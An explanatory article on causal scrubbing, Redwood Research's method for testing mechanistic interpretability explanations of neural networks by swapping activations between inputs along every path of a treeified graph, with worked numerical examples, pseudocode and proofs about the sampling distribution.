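# Causal scrubbing: testing explanations of neural networks, and why the number of paths through a network grows so fast

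## Neural networks as graphs of computations

Causal scrubbing is a method for testing explanations of how a neural network produces its behaviour. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, introduced it in *Causal Scrubbing*, posted online in December 2022. A researcher first states which internal parts of a network matter for some behaviour and what each of them computes. An algorithm then replaces the network's internal values wherever doing so should preserve the behaviour if the explanation is correct, and the researcher measures how much of the behaviour survives. A large drop in performance means that the explanation is wrong or incomplete. The method treats the network as a graph and feeds a separate input into every path through the explained part, which takes a lot of computation because the number of paths can grow exponentially with the network's depth.

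A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed while the intermediate results vary with the input. An *activation* is the value that one part of the network computes on a given input. It may be a single number but is usually a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers.

*Loss* measures how wrong the network's output is. A language model reads some text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. This is about 0.69 if the probability was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. Researchers average the loss over many examples, and a model's low average loss on a dataset is a behaviour they can try to explain.

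### A graph with five nodes

A *computational graph* is a diagram of a function. Each *node* stands for a computation, and each *edge* is an arrow showing that the result of one computation feeds into another. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, use a small example with two layers, f₀ and f₁, and two nodes that only add:

$$A = x + f_0(x), \qquad Y = A + f_1(A)$$

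To have some numbers to work with, suppose that f₀ doubles whatever it receives and f₁ squares it, and that the input is 3.

| Node | Receives | Computes | Activation when x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | – | the input itself | 3 |
| f₀ | x | twice its input | 6 |
| A | x and f₀ | the sum | 9 |
| f₁ | A | the square | 81 |
| Y | A and f₁ | the sum | 90 |

The graph has six edges, one for each entry in the "Receives" column. All of them point forwards, and no route leads back to a node it has already left. A *path* is a route along the edges from the input node to the output node, and two paths differ if they differ in at least one edge. This graph has four:

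- x → A → Y
- x → f₀ → A → Y
- x → A → f₁ → Y
- x → f₀ → A → f₁ → Y

Written out in full, the function is Y = x + f₀(x) + f₁(x + f₀(x)), where x appears four times, once for each path. The output generally can't be split into a separate contribution from each path. Here, f₁ squares the sum of the values from its two paths, which gives (3 + 6)² = 81, whereas squaring each value separately and then adding would give 3² + 6² = 45.

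Many graphs can represent the same function. One can merge f₀ and A into a single node, or split f₁ into several functions that add up to it. One can also append a node that compares Y with the correct answer and outputs the loss. Redwood Research usually does this so that the graph's output is the quantity to be explained.

### The parts of a transformer

Most research in this area concerns the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the now common way of drawing one as a graph. The model first splits the text into tokens and looks up a vector for each, the *token embedding*. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each made up of several *attention heads* followed by an *MLP layer*. An unembedding step turns the final vector at each position into a score, or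 logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores are converted into probabilities. Much of this research studies GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that has twelve layers with twelve heads each. Drawn as a graph, as *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes, it has 144 nodes for heads and 12 for MLP layers, besides its input and output.

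An attention head moves information from one position in the text to another. From the vector at each position it computes three shorter vectors by multiplying with three learned matrices: a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. For a given position i, the head takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every position j up to and including i. A function called softmax turns the resulting scores into weights that are positive and sum to one. The head then adds up the values according to those weights and multiplies the result by an output matrix:

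$$\text{output}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j$$

Here v_j is the value at position j, and A_ij is the weight that position i places on it. Queries and keys determine where information comes from, and values determine what information is moved. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two functions are separable, and explanations of heads often address them one at a time.

An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer processes each position independently of the others. It multiplies the vector at that position by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, which researchers call neurons, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

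The *residual stream* connects these parts. It is a running sum, kept at each position, that starts as the token embedding. Every head and MLP layer takes the current sum as input and adds its output to it. Components never overwrite the sum, but a later component can cancel an earlier contribution by adding its negative.

Suppose for simplicity that the components run one after another, and call the embedding e, the computation of the k-th component g_k and its output o_k. Then

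$$o_k = g_k(e + o_1 + o_2 + \dots + o_{k-1})$$

Every earlier output is a term in the sum on which g_k operates. If o₁ changes while all the other terms stay as they are, the input to the second component changes by exactly that difference, and so does the input to the fiftieth. The graph therefore needs an edge from each component to every later one, however many layers lie between them. In a plain chain of layers, g₃(g₂(g₁(x))), the first can affect the third only by way of the second. (Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so no edge joins them.)

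These long-range edges belong to an equivalent way of writing the network's function, and the actual program doesn't contain them. It maintains only the sum, which takes far less computation, as Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) note in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Layer normalisation complicates this picture because it rescales the sum before each component, so the contributions share a common scale factor. Elhage and colleagues set this aside by absorbing most of the step into the neighbouring weights.

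These graphs get large. An earlier component can influence an attention head through the head's query, key or value, and researchers often draw those as three separate edges. Conmy and colleagues count about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small. If every token position gets its own copy of each node, the count also depends on the text's length. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) reports an average of more than 580,000 edges for GPT-2 small on one set of short sentences, and over 25 million for the larger Llama-3-8B.

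An edge marks only a possible influence, and most of these edges may matter very little. The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one, while a single head often works with only 64 or 128, so two heads can easily use directions that do not overlap. Experiments are needed to find out which influences are real for a given behaviour.

### What a mechanistic explanation claims

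Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer the algorithm that a trained network's weights carry out. An explanation of this kind must do more than predict the network's outputs correctly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model produce the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the steps of the explanation also match the model's internal steps.

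People do modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, by adding two numbers and subtracting the modulus if the total is too large. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes a small transformer that learned to do this task quite differently, using Fourier transforms. Saying that the network adds and then wraps around would predict every answer it got right, but would be false as an account of its mechanism.

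For a real language model the standard example is Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They gave GPT-2 small unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model continues with "Mary". Over 100,000 examples the model gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Their explanation has three steps:

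1. Some heads detect that "John" has already occurred and signal the duplication.
2. Other heads use that signal to alter the queries of a third group, which lowers the attention this group pays to "John".
3. The third group, the "name mover" heads, attends to the name that remains and copies it to the output.

Several supporting groups bring the total to 26 heads, which Wang and colleagues call a *circuit*. A circuit is a subset of a network's nodes and edges that, according to the researcher, carries out a behaviour. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) had already introduced the term for image-recognition networks, and traced how detectors for simple lines and curves combine into detectors for more complex curves. Its nodes were features, meaning directions in the space of activations, rather than whole components such as heads.

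Researchers haven't settled on what the nodes should be, because neurons and attention heads often respond to several unrelated things. The choice also changes the size of the graph. In the models that Li and Subramani (2026) examined in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, a graph of attention heads and MLP layers has between 234 and 1,188 nodes, while a graph of individual neurons has at least 229,376.

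A circuit identifies only where in a network something happens. A full explanation also describes what each part computes, and these descriptions have proved awkward to test.

### Ablation, and the question Redwood asked

The usual test is *ablation*, which means disabling a part of the network and measuring the effect. The simplest version sets the part's output to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results and used an average activation instead, while Redwood Research prefers the activation from another, randomly chosen input. With any of these replacements, if the explanation is right, performance should drop when a researcher removes the parts that supposedly matter and hold up when the researcher removes the rest. Redwood cites Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum's work on the modular-addition network, where zeroing the few frequencies the Fourier method was supposed to use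 greatly raised the loss and zeroing random other frequencies had no effect.

This is good evidence, but ablation results can mislead. When Wang and colleagues disabled the name mover heads, other heads that normally did not copy the name began to copy it, and the damage was smaller than the importance of the disabled heads would suggest. A part can also be necessary for a task merely because it is necessary for nearly everything. Li and Subramani extracted circuits of heads and MLP layers for six tasks in five models, then ablated each circuit and tested every task. Disabling a task's own circuit lowered accuracy, but with one of their two extraction methods, the drop was on average only 0.7 percentage points larger than the drop from disabling other tasks' circuits. With the other method, the difference was 5.4 points.

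Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues observe in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, an earlier draft of the Redwood work, that ablation is much better suited to testing claims about which components matter than claims about what information they process. For example, disabling the heads that detect the second "John" can show that the model needs their output, but not whether that output encodes the position of the first "John", as Wang and colleagues believe, or the name itself.

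So researchers devised further tests case by case. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, concluded that certain MLP layers store facts. They supported this by editing the weights of one such layer so that the model would place Seattle's Space Needle in Paris, then checking its answers. A team at Anthropic offered six lines of evidence that in-context learning, a model's ability to adapt to the text it has been given, comes from induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. Wang and colleagues devised three criteria and reported that their circuit failed the hardest versions of them. Each approach was reasonable, but nobody could compare the three explanations on a common scale.

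Redwood Research posed this problem in a 2022 post. It wrote that any work of this kind must answer the question "how well does this interpretation explain the phenomenon being studied?", and that existing papers had answered it with ad hoc methods. To judge a result, a reader had to understand both the explanation and the phenomenon in depth and then rely on personal judgement, which does not scale to larger models or larger teams. Redwood wanted something closer to property-based testing in software, where a programmer states a property that the code should have and the computer generates the test cases. The procedure had to be general enough for complex explanations and sensitive enough to rank better explanations above worse ones. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of causal methods in interpretability, still found that most studies used ad hoc evaluations.

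Causal tracing, a superficially similar technique, searches for the places in a network that matter. Meng and colleagues add random noise to the embeddings of a subject such as "Space Needle", then restore individual activations to their original values to see which of them bring back the right answer. Causal scrubbing instead starts from a finished explanation and removes every influence that the explanation treats as irrelevant.

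## Writing an explanation as a testable hypothesis

A program can remove those influences only if the researcher has written the explanation in a form the program can process. Redwood Research starts with the behaviour, which it defines as a function f that takes one example from a dataset and returns a number. The goal is to explain the average of that number over the dataset. For a language model, the number is usually the loss, so each example includes the correct next token as well as the text. The choice of dataset also helps define the behaviour. For example, to study how a model continues repeated pairs of tokens, a researcher can keep only texts in which token A was followed by token B earlier and A has just appeared again.

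A *hypothesis* about f has three parts, written (G, I, c):

- The *model graph* G is a computational graph that computes f.
- The *interpretation graph* I is a smaller graph whose nodes compute things a person can understand, such as whether a number is greater than 3.
- The *correspondence* c maps each node of I to the node of G that, according to the researcher, does the same job.

G must be *extensionally equal* to f, which means that both give the same output on every input in the domain, even if they compute it differently. This depends on the domain, so x and x² are extensionally equal if the only inputs are 0 and 1, but not if 2 is also an input.

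The correspondence c must be an injective graph homomorphism. "Injective" means that c maps different nodes of I to different nodes of G. "Homomorphism" means that if I has an edge from one node to another, G has an edge in the same direction between their counterparts. G therefore contains a copy of I, usually along with many other nodes and edges. Each graph has one input node and one output node, and c maps input to input and output to output. Both input nodes accept the same data, so either graph can run on any example.

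Any node or edge that the graph I leaves out is also part of the hypothesis. The nodes of G that c maps to are the *important* nodes, and the researcher is claiming that all the others are *unimportant* for this behaviour. In one of Chan and colleagues' hypotheses about a two-layer language model, I had the same structure as G except that it lacked one edge, from the first layer to the values of the induction heads. The hypothesis was only that this one influence did not matter, and it didn't specify what any node computed.

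### Two comparisons and an OR

Redwood illustrates the definition with a network whose input consists of three numbers, z₁, z₂ and z₃, and a true-or-false label y. Nodes A, B and C each receive all three numbers. Node D receives the results of A, B and C, and the output node computes the loss by comparing D with the label. The researcher proposes the following:

| Node of I | Computes | Counterpart in G | Unimportant inputs to the counterpart |
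|---|---|---|---|
| A′ | whether z₁ > 3 | A | z₂, z₃ |
| B′ | whether z₂ > 3 | B | z₁, z₃ |
| D′ | whether A′ or B′ is true | D | C |

C and z₃ have no counterpart in I, so the researcher is claiming that neither matters. The rule in I can disagree with the label. If the dataset contained the numbers 5, 6 and 7 with the label "false", D′ would still be true, and the hypothesis would imply that the network gets this example wrong.

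The correspondence c only pairs A′ with A. It contains no rule for translating between their values, even though A′ is true or false and the activation of A may be a vector of several hundred numbers. The researcher may well believe that A's activation represents the answer to "is z₁ greater than 3?", but causal scrubbing tests a weaker claim.

Each node of I sorts the inputs into *equivalence classes*, which are groups of inputs on which that node has the same value. The claim under test is that inputs in the same class are interchangeable at the corresponding node of G. Their activations there may differ, but swapping one for the other should not affect the behaviour. With four inputs, the classes look like this:

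| Input (z₁, z₂, z₃, y) | A′ | B′ | D′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 6, 7, true) | true | true | true |
| (8, 0, 4, true) | true | false | true |
| (1, 6, 7, true) | false | true | true |
| (2, 3, 9, false) | false | false | false |

Suppose the network is running on (5, 6, 7, true). Its activation at A may come from (8, 0, 4, true) instead, because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. That input can't supply the activation at B, because 6 is greater than 3 and 0 is not, but (1, 6, 7, true) can. Either of these two inputs can supply the activation at D, and any input can supply the one at C. Chan and colleagues show that unimportant nodes can be treated like the rest by giving them counterparts in I with only one possible value, which puts every input in the same class.

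The labels on the classes don't affect which swaps are permitted. If A′ computed whether z₁ is *at most* 3, and D′ were adjusted to match, the classes and the permitted swaps would be the same. *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point formally. The algorithm uses the interpretation graph only to pick inputs that agree on the value of a node. Redwood considers this enough for a meaningful test, though not to eliminate every incorrect hypothesis.

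Two inputs must agree exactly to be in the same class. If a node of I computes a continuous quantity, such as an average to many decimal places, hardly any two inputs will share a value, so there will be almost nothing to swap. Very detailed conditions cause the same problem. Probably only one text on the web has a given first name at positions 12, 45 and 317 and a given surname right after each. Redwood calls its position on exact agreement inconsistent, since it requires this for swaps but accepts hypotheses that preserve performance only approximately. It has tried letting a hypothesis assign probabilities to swaps, so that nearly equal inputs could replace each other, but some conceptual problems remained unsolved.

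### Rewriting the model graph

The correspondence pairs nodes one to one, but real networks are seldom organized that way. An attention head may do several jobs, or share a job with other heads. Researchers therefore rewrite G, and often I as well, until the pairing becomes natural. Redwood allows any rewrite of G that still computes f exactly.

The simplest rewrite duplicates a node. If two later parts of the network use one head's output for different purposes, the researcher draws the head twice so that each copy can have its own counterpart in I.

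When several components compute the same feature, as the name mover heads do in the circuit that Wang and colleagues described, the researcher can merge them into a single node of G, so that their activations always come from the same input. The researcher can instead duplicate the feature's node in I, so that each component has its own counterpart and its activation may come from a different input. The hypothesis that keeps the components separate is stronger, because it implies that they need to agree only on the feature's value.

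A researcher may also believe that only part of an activation carries the feature, for example its component along a certain direction. Any vector is the sum of its projection onto a subspace and a remainder at right angles to that subspace. The rewritten graph has separate nodes for the projection, the remainder and their sum, and only the projection has a counterpart in I.

Another rewrite separates an activation into a prediction and an error:

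$$a = b + (a - b)$$

Here a is the activation and b is any function of the input that the researcher thinks approximates it. The identity a = b + (a − b) holds however bad the approximation is. The researcher then claims that only b matters, so the error a − b can be replaced with the error from a random other input. If b is a poor prediction, the error will contain information that the network uses, and replacing it will lower performance. This is particularly useful for continuous quantities, because the researcher can test a formula for the activation without finding inputs with exactly the same value.

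Chan and colleagues used this identity on three heads in the first layer of their two-layer model. These heads attend mostly to copies of the current token, anywhere in the text. Because a first-layer head takes only token embeddings as input, attending to an earlier copy of "Democratic" gives the same result as attending to the current one. The heads should therefore behave almost as if they attended only to their own position, even though their attention patterns look quite different. Chan and colleagues set b to the output each head would have if it attended only to its own position, and took the difference between the head's real output and b from another text.

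The error term also matters for sparse autoencoders, which are small additional networks trained to describe an activation in terms of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Geiger and colleagues note that in practice these never reconstruct the activation perfectly. A graph that replaced the activation with its reconstruction would compute a different function from f, so a researcher who wants to use the features as nodes of G has to include the reconstruction error as a node too.

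A Redwood researcher pointed out in the discussion of the method that the parts could be products of two functions as well as sums, although the team had never needed a product.

### A neuron that carries two features

Rewriting also provides a way to deal with *polysemantic* neurons, which respond to several unrelated features. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, studied a model simple enough to solve on paper. They focused on *superposition*, in which a network represents features along directions that are not at right angles, so that the features interfere with one another. The smallest case has two features and one neuron. The task is to compute

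$$y = v_1 x_1^2 + v_2 x_2^2$$

where x₁ and x₂ are the strengths of two independent features, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and v₁ and v₂ state how important they are. The network has one neuron, which squares a weighted sum, and a constant β:

$$\tilde{y} = (w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2)^2 + \beta$$

Training adjusts w₁, w₂ and β to minimise the squared error. One neuron cannot do the task exactly, because expanding the square produces a cross term that is absent from y:

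$$\tilde{y} = w_1^2 x_1^2 + w_2^2 x_2^2 + 2 w_1 w_2 x_1 x_2 + \beta$$

The cross term is the interference between the features. With the best choice of β, the general formula of Scherlis and colleagues for the expected loss becomes

$$(k-1)\left[(w_1^2 - v_1)^2 + (w_2^2 - v_2)^2\right] + 4 w_1^2 w_2^2$$

where k is the kurtosis, the average of x⁴. It is 3 for a bell curve and higher for a feature that is usually zero and occasionally large. Suppose that both features have importance 1, and that each is zero 90% of the time and otherwise equally likely to be √10 or −√10. The variance is then 1 and k is 10, and the neuron has these options:

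| What the neuron represents | w₁² | w₂² | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| One feature | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Both features | 0.82 | 0.82 | 3.27 |

Representing both features is by far the best option. Interference occurs only when both are active, which happens on one input in a hundred, and it does less harm than ignoring a feature altogether. For two equally important features, sharing the neuron is better whenever k is above 3. The advantage disappears if one feature matters far more than the other. When k is 10, the best neuron ignores the less important feature once the other is at least 4.5 times as important.

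Chan and colleagues explain this network by using its expanded form as the model graph. The two squared terms become separate nodes, each with a counterpart in I that depends on one feature, and the interference term becomes an unimportant node. Each node that needs explaining carries a single feature, even though the neuron carries two.

Causal scrubbing then takes the interference from another input chosen at random. In the example above, interference shifts the output by about 16, up or down, on the 1% of inputs where both features are active. After the swap, it shifts the output by the same amount just as often, but on unrelated inputs. The interference was uncorrelated with the rest of the error, so the expected loss stays at 3.27. The hypothesis therefore accounts for the network's performance even though it doesn't predict the interference on any particular input.

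The result would be different if another component of the network cancelled the interference exactly by subtracting the cross term. This would bring the loss down to about 0.6. If the researcher overlooked this component and swapped only the interference, a random cross term would replace the original, but the component would still subtract the original. The loss would rise to about 5.9, and the researcher would learn that the hypothesis had left something out.

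Chan and colleagues would treat larger networks the same way, by copying a group of neurons once for every feature it helps to compute. The explanation then becomes as large as the network would be if each neuron helped to compute only one feature, and they do not see how to avoid this. The rewrite also does not help researchers find the features, which they have to propose before they can test anything.

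### Specificity

A hypothesis can describe the same function in more or less detail. In Redwood's example, a researcher could merge A, B, C and D into one node and claim only that it computes whether z₁ or z₂ is greater than 3. The only swap would then replace the whole node's activation with one from an input that gives the same answer. The original hypothesis permits that swap at D and many others, such as taking A from one input, B from another and C from a third. It is therefore more *specific*, meaning that it makes more claims about the mechanism and permits more swaps.

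The extra swaps can expose a hypothesis that describes the wrong mechanism. Suppose A computes the larger of z₁ and z₂, D checks whether this is greater than 3, and the network ignores B. The network always gives the right answer, so the merged hypothesis passes. Under the detailed hypothesis, A may receive its z₂ from a random input, and D gives the wrong answer whenever that number is greater than 3 but neither the original z₁ nor the original z₂ is.

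*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (2023), an evaluation of the method on small artificial graphs, recommends reading every claim about a node "up to extensional equivalence", meaning that the claim covers the node's output for each input but not how the node computes it. If a single node of I sorts a list, the hypothesis covers every sorting algorithm, including Quicksort and Mergesort. Buck Shlegeris, one of the developers of causal scrubbing, replied that a researcher can separate the two by giving the steps of Quicksort their own nodes, so that a network that used Mergesort would fail the test.

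At the other extreme, a rewrite can fit the behaviour perfectly but reveal nothing about how the network produces it. A researcher may replace G with a lookup table that lists the output for every input, since the table is extensionally equal to f. If the network's loss is always zero, the researcher may even replace the whole graph with the constant zero. Chan and colleagues accept this because they designed causal scrubbing to check whether a given interpretation is faithful, not to ensure that it is interesting. They prefer more specific explanations, other things being equal, but offer no measure of specificity. *Practical Pitfalls* argues that a good evaluation should include one.

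Chan and colleagues nevertheless list the freedom to rewrite the network among the biggest theoretical problems with their approach. Two researchers may rewrite the same network into graphs with different shapes, and there may then be no way to combine their hypotheses. This matters if one researcher wants to challenge the other's explanation by adding details to it.

Shlegeris later regretted presenting causal scrubbing as a test of hypotheses, and preferred to call it a way of working out a strong prediction that follows from a hypothesis. The prediction is that the average output of G will stay the same when all the permitted swaps happen at once.

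## The scrubbing algorithm, step by step

Causal scrubbing makes as many permitted swaps of activations as it can in a single run of the network. Chan and colleagues think of the hypothesis as a blacklist, so any swap is allowed unless the hypothesis rules it out. Whenever the algorithm needs an activation, it finds all the inputs in the dataset that could supply it under the hypothesis and picks one at random. It then does the same for every activation that feeds into the first.

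Short descriptions of the method tend to leave out this last step. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey that lists causal scrubbing as one of two popular ways to verify a circuit, describes it as replacing activations with those from inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent. That is accurate for one swap, but the repetition makes the test much stricter and requires much more computation.

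### The procedure

In the pseudocode below, n and m are nodes of the interpretation graph I, and c(n) is the counterpart of n in the model graph G. A *parent* of a node is any node with an edge to that node.

```
estimate(hypothesis, dataset):
    repeat many times:
        ref = random input from dataset
        record scrub(output node of I, ref)
    return the average of the recorded values

scrub(n, x):
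    g = c(n)
    if g is the input node:
        return x
    r = random input from dataset
    for each parent p of g:
        if p = c(m) for some parent m of n:
            new_x = random input from dataset
                    on which m has the same value as on x
            value[p] = scrub(m, new_x)
        else:
            value[p] = activation of p when G runs normally on r
    return the result of running g on these values
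```

Each run starts with a random *reference input*, whose label serves as the correct answer for that run. The algorithm begins at the output node and works backwards. For each important parent, it draws a new input on which the parent's counterpart in I has the same value as on the current input. It then moves to that parent, treats the new input as the current one and repeats the procedure.

For a node's unimportant parents, the algorithm draws one random input without restriction, runs the original network on it, and copies the activations of all these parents. The recursion ends at the input node. As the recursion returns, each important node performs its usual computation on the values it receives, so the network's weights never change.

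Each run gives one number, usually a loss, and the algorithm averages these numbers over many runs. If the hypothesis is right, the average should be close to the original network's average. Chan and colleagues used 2,000 runs for each hypothesis about one small transformer.

### One run from start to finish

In the small example network with nodes A, B, C and D, the hypothesis is that A checks whether z₁ > 3, B checks whether z₂ > 3, D checks whether either is true, and C doesn't matter. Suppose the dataset contains only the four inputs used earlier: (5, 6, 7, true), (8, 0, 4, true), (1, 6, 7, true) and (2, 3, 9, false). Drawn in full, the graph has one input node that feeds four nodes that each read one component: z₁, z₂, z₃ or the label.

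The table lists every draw in one possible run. "Options" is the number of inputs in the dataset that meet the condition.

| Drawn for | Current input | Condition | Options | Input drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | – | none | 4 | (5, 6, 7, true) |
| Label | (5, 6, 7, true) | label is true | 3 | (1, 6, 7, true) |
| D | (5, 6, 7, true) | D′ is true | 3 | (8, 0, 4, true) |
| A | (8, 0, 4, true) | A′ is true | 2 | (5, 6, 7, true) |
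| B | (8, 0, 4, true) | B′ is false | 2 | (2, 3, 9, false) |
| C | – | none | 4 | (1, 6, 7, true) |
| z₁ into A | (5, 6, 7, true) | z₁ is 5 | 1 | (5, 6, 7, true) |
| z₂ and z₃ into A | – | none | 4 | (2, 3, 9, false) |
| z₂ into B | (2, 3, 9, false) | z₂ is 3 | 1 | (2, 3, 9, false) |
| z₁ and z₃ into B | – | none | 4 | (8, 0, 4, true) |

A therefore runs on 5, 3 and 9, B on 8, 3 and 4, and C on 1, 6 and 7. If the network works as the researcher believes, A outputs true because 5 is greater than 3, and B outputs false because 3 is not greater than 3. D then outputs true, which matches the label.

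The inputs drawn for the reference, D, A and B only restrict later draws and never enter the network. The input drawn for D coordinates A and B. In the reference input, both z₁ and z₂ are greater than 3, but the input drawn for D is (8, 0, 4, true), where only z₁ is. A then has to receive a z₁ greater than 3 and B has to receive a z₂ of 3 or less, so D gets a combination of answers that occurs in the data.

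This works only because the algorithm matches inputs on the value of the parent. The pseudocode in Chan and colleagues' draft matched them on the value of the node itself, and Redwood corrected this in the published version. Under the draft's rule, A and B could each have received any input for which D′ is true. One of the three such inputs has z₁ ≤ 3 and another has z₂ ≤ 3. In one out of nine such runs, A and B would therefore both have output "false", making D's output wrong even with a correct hypothesis.

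Now suppose the hypothesis is wrong because C checks whether z₂ > 3, while B always outputs false. The original network still gets all four inputs right, since D receives the same information from C as it would have from B. But the scrubbed model takes C's activation from a random input, and C says "true" half the time whatever the reference input is:

- If the reference is (2, 3, 9, false), D should output false, but a random "true" from C makes it wrong half the time.
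- If the reference is one of the other three, the input drawn for D is (1, 6, 7, true) one time in three. A then outputs false and the right answer depends on C, which fails half the time. This gives an error rate of one in six.

Overall, the scrubbed model gets 25% of its answers wrong (¼ × ½ + ¾ × ⅙), which exposes the mistake.

### The treeified model

In the run above, A received z₁ = 5, B received z₁ = 8 and C received z₁ = 1. This can't happen in an ordinary run, where all three nodes receive the same input. To show what the algorithm is doing, Redwood rewrites the graph as a tree in which every path from input to output has its own copy of the input. This tree is the *treeified model*, and running it on the inputs the algorithm has drawn gives the *scrubbed model*.

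The example has ten paths. Nine carry one of the three numbers through A, B or C, and the tenth carries the label. With the inputs from the table filled in, the tree looks like this:

```
output
├── D
│   ├── A
│   │   ├── z₁ = 5      from (5, 6, 7, true)
│   │   ├── z₂ = 3      from (2, 3, 9, false)
│   │   └── z₃ = 9      from (2, 3, 9, false)
│   ├── B
│   │   ├── z₁ = 8      from (8, 0, 4, true)
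│   │   ├── z₂ = 3      from (2, 3, 9, false)
│   │   └── z₃ = 4      from (8, 0, 4, true)
│   └── C
│       ├── z₁ = 1      from (1, 6, 7, true)
│       ├── z₂ = 6      from (1, 6, 7, true)
│       └── z₃ = 7      from (1, 6, 7, true)
└── label = true        from (1, 6, 7, true)
```

If all ten copies hold the same input, the tree gives the same output as the original graph. The tree also shows why swapping an activation is equivalent to swapping inputs. A's activation depends only on the three copies of the input below it, and these copies can affect the output only through A. Suppose all ten copies hold (5, 6, 7, true) and a researcher wants A's activation from (8, 0, 4, true). The researcher can paste in that activation directly, or put (8, 0, 4, true) into the three copies below A and let A compute it. Everything after A receives the same value either way. In the original graph, changing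 the input would also change B and C.

A node that feeds several others appears in the tree several times, and its copies can have different activations. The formula for the earlier five-node graph is already a tree, and giving each occurrence of x its own subscript produces

$$Y = x_1 + f_0(x_2) + f_1(x_3 + f_0(x_4))$$

If f₀ doubles its input and f₁ squares it, setting every x to 3 gives 90, as before. Changing only x₂ to 1 gives 3 + 2 + 81 = 86, because the copy of f₀ that feeds the final sum now outputs 2, while the copy that feeds f₁ still outputs 6. Causal scrubbing can therefore test claims about what a component contributes along one path without changing what it contributes along others.

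The pseudocode traverses the original graph one path at a time instead of building the tree. This gives the same result, but the running time still grows with the number of paths, so Conmy and colleagues call the method impractical for somewhat complicated hypotheses.

The tree therefore contains restricted swaps below important nodes and unrestricted swaps below unimportant ones. Most circuit tests make only unrestricted swaps, all outside the circuit, and run the circuit itself on the original input. Causal scrubbing intervenes on both the circuit and the rest of the network, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out.

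Causal scrubbing is a demanding standard. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) extracted small circuits from transformers in which most weights are zero, and reported that the circuits were not fully faithful by this standard. The paper divides causal scrubbing into two conditions. In early experiments, one condition alone was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation, which replaces activations with their average, so the researchers validated their circuits with mean ablation instead.

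### What the swaps preserve

A researcher could choose among permitted swaps in many ways, such as making only one swap at a time or always preferring the input that most resembles the current one. In an appendix, Redwood Research justifies the algorithm's method with two mathematical results.

Both results describe the joint distribution of the inputs that causal scrubbing samples. As before, we give every unimportant node a single-valued counterpart in I, and then we treeify both graphs. If the tree has n copies of the input, causal scrubbing draws n inputs from this joint distribution and runs the tree on them.

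As a result, the values arriving at each node of I keep their usual joint distribution, meaning that each combination of values occurs as often as it would if a single random input filled every copy. In the example, the output node receives D′ and the label. Both are true on three of the four inputs and both are false on the other. Scrubbed runs produce the same proportions, even though D′ and the label may come from different inputs. If the algorithm drew the two independently, they would disagree in three runs out of eight.

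The proof starts from the input drawn for each node. Considered on its own, this input has the same distribution as a random input from the dataset. This is true of the reference input by definition. Suppose it is also true of the current input x, and let K be one of the equivalence classes from which the algorithm will draw the next input, x′. For any input a in K,

$$P(x' = a) = P(x \in K)\,P(a \mid K) = P(a)$$

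because x falls in K as often as a random input does, and the algorithm then picks a member of K with its usual frequency. By repeating this argument, one can work backwards from the output to every node in the tree.

Now consider any node u and the input drawn for it. The algorithm gives each parent of u an input on which the parent has the same value as on u's input. So u receives exactly the values that it would receive if all of I ran on u's input. As u's input is distributed like a random one from the dataset, so are these values. (The published appendix says that the values have a "product distribution", which would make them independent. Its proof shows that they keep their joint distribution, as Chan and colleagues' draft says.)

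Many other distributions also have this property. For example, running the network unchanged puts the same input in every copy. Redwood also showed that, of these distributions, causal scrubbing uses the one with the most *entropy*, a measure of unpredictability. A choice among 2ᵏ equally likely options has k bits of entropy, so choosing one of four inputs at random has 2 bits.

The proof goes through the tree from the output towards the copies of the input. Each stage uses a *cut*, a set of edges that separates the output from all the copies. The first cut consists of the edges into the output node. The joint distribution of the values on these edges is already determined, so no alternative can have more entropy.

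Next, move the cut past one node. Let y be the value that the node outputs, v the list of values that it receives and w the values on all the other edges in the cut. Moving the cut replaces y with v. Since y is a function of v,

$$H(v, w) = H(y, w) + H(v) - H(y) - I(v; w \mid y)$$

Here H is entropy, and I(v; w | y) is conditional mutual information, the information that v and w still carry about each other once y is known. (This I is not the interpretation graph.) H(v) and H(y) are fixed because each node must keep its usual inputs, and the previous stage already made H(y, w) as large as possible. The last term can't be negative, so the total is largest when that term is zero. Causal scrubbing makes it zero because it considers only y when drawing an input for the node. The argument continues until the cut reaches the copies of the input. If the number of possible inputs is finite, no other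 distribution reaches the maximum entropy.

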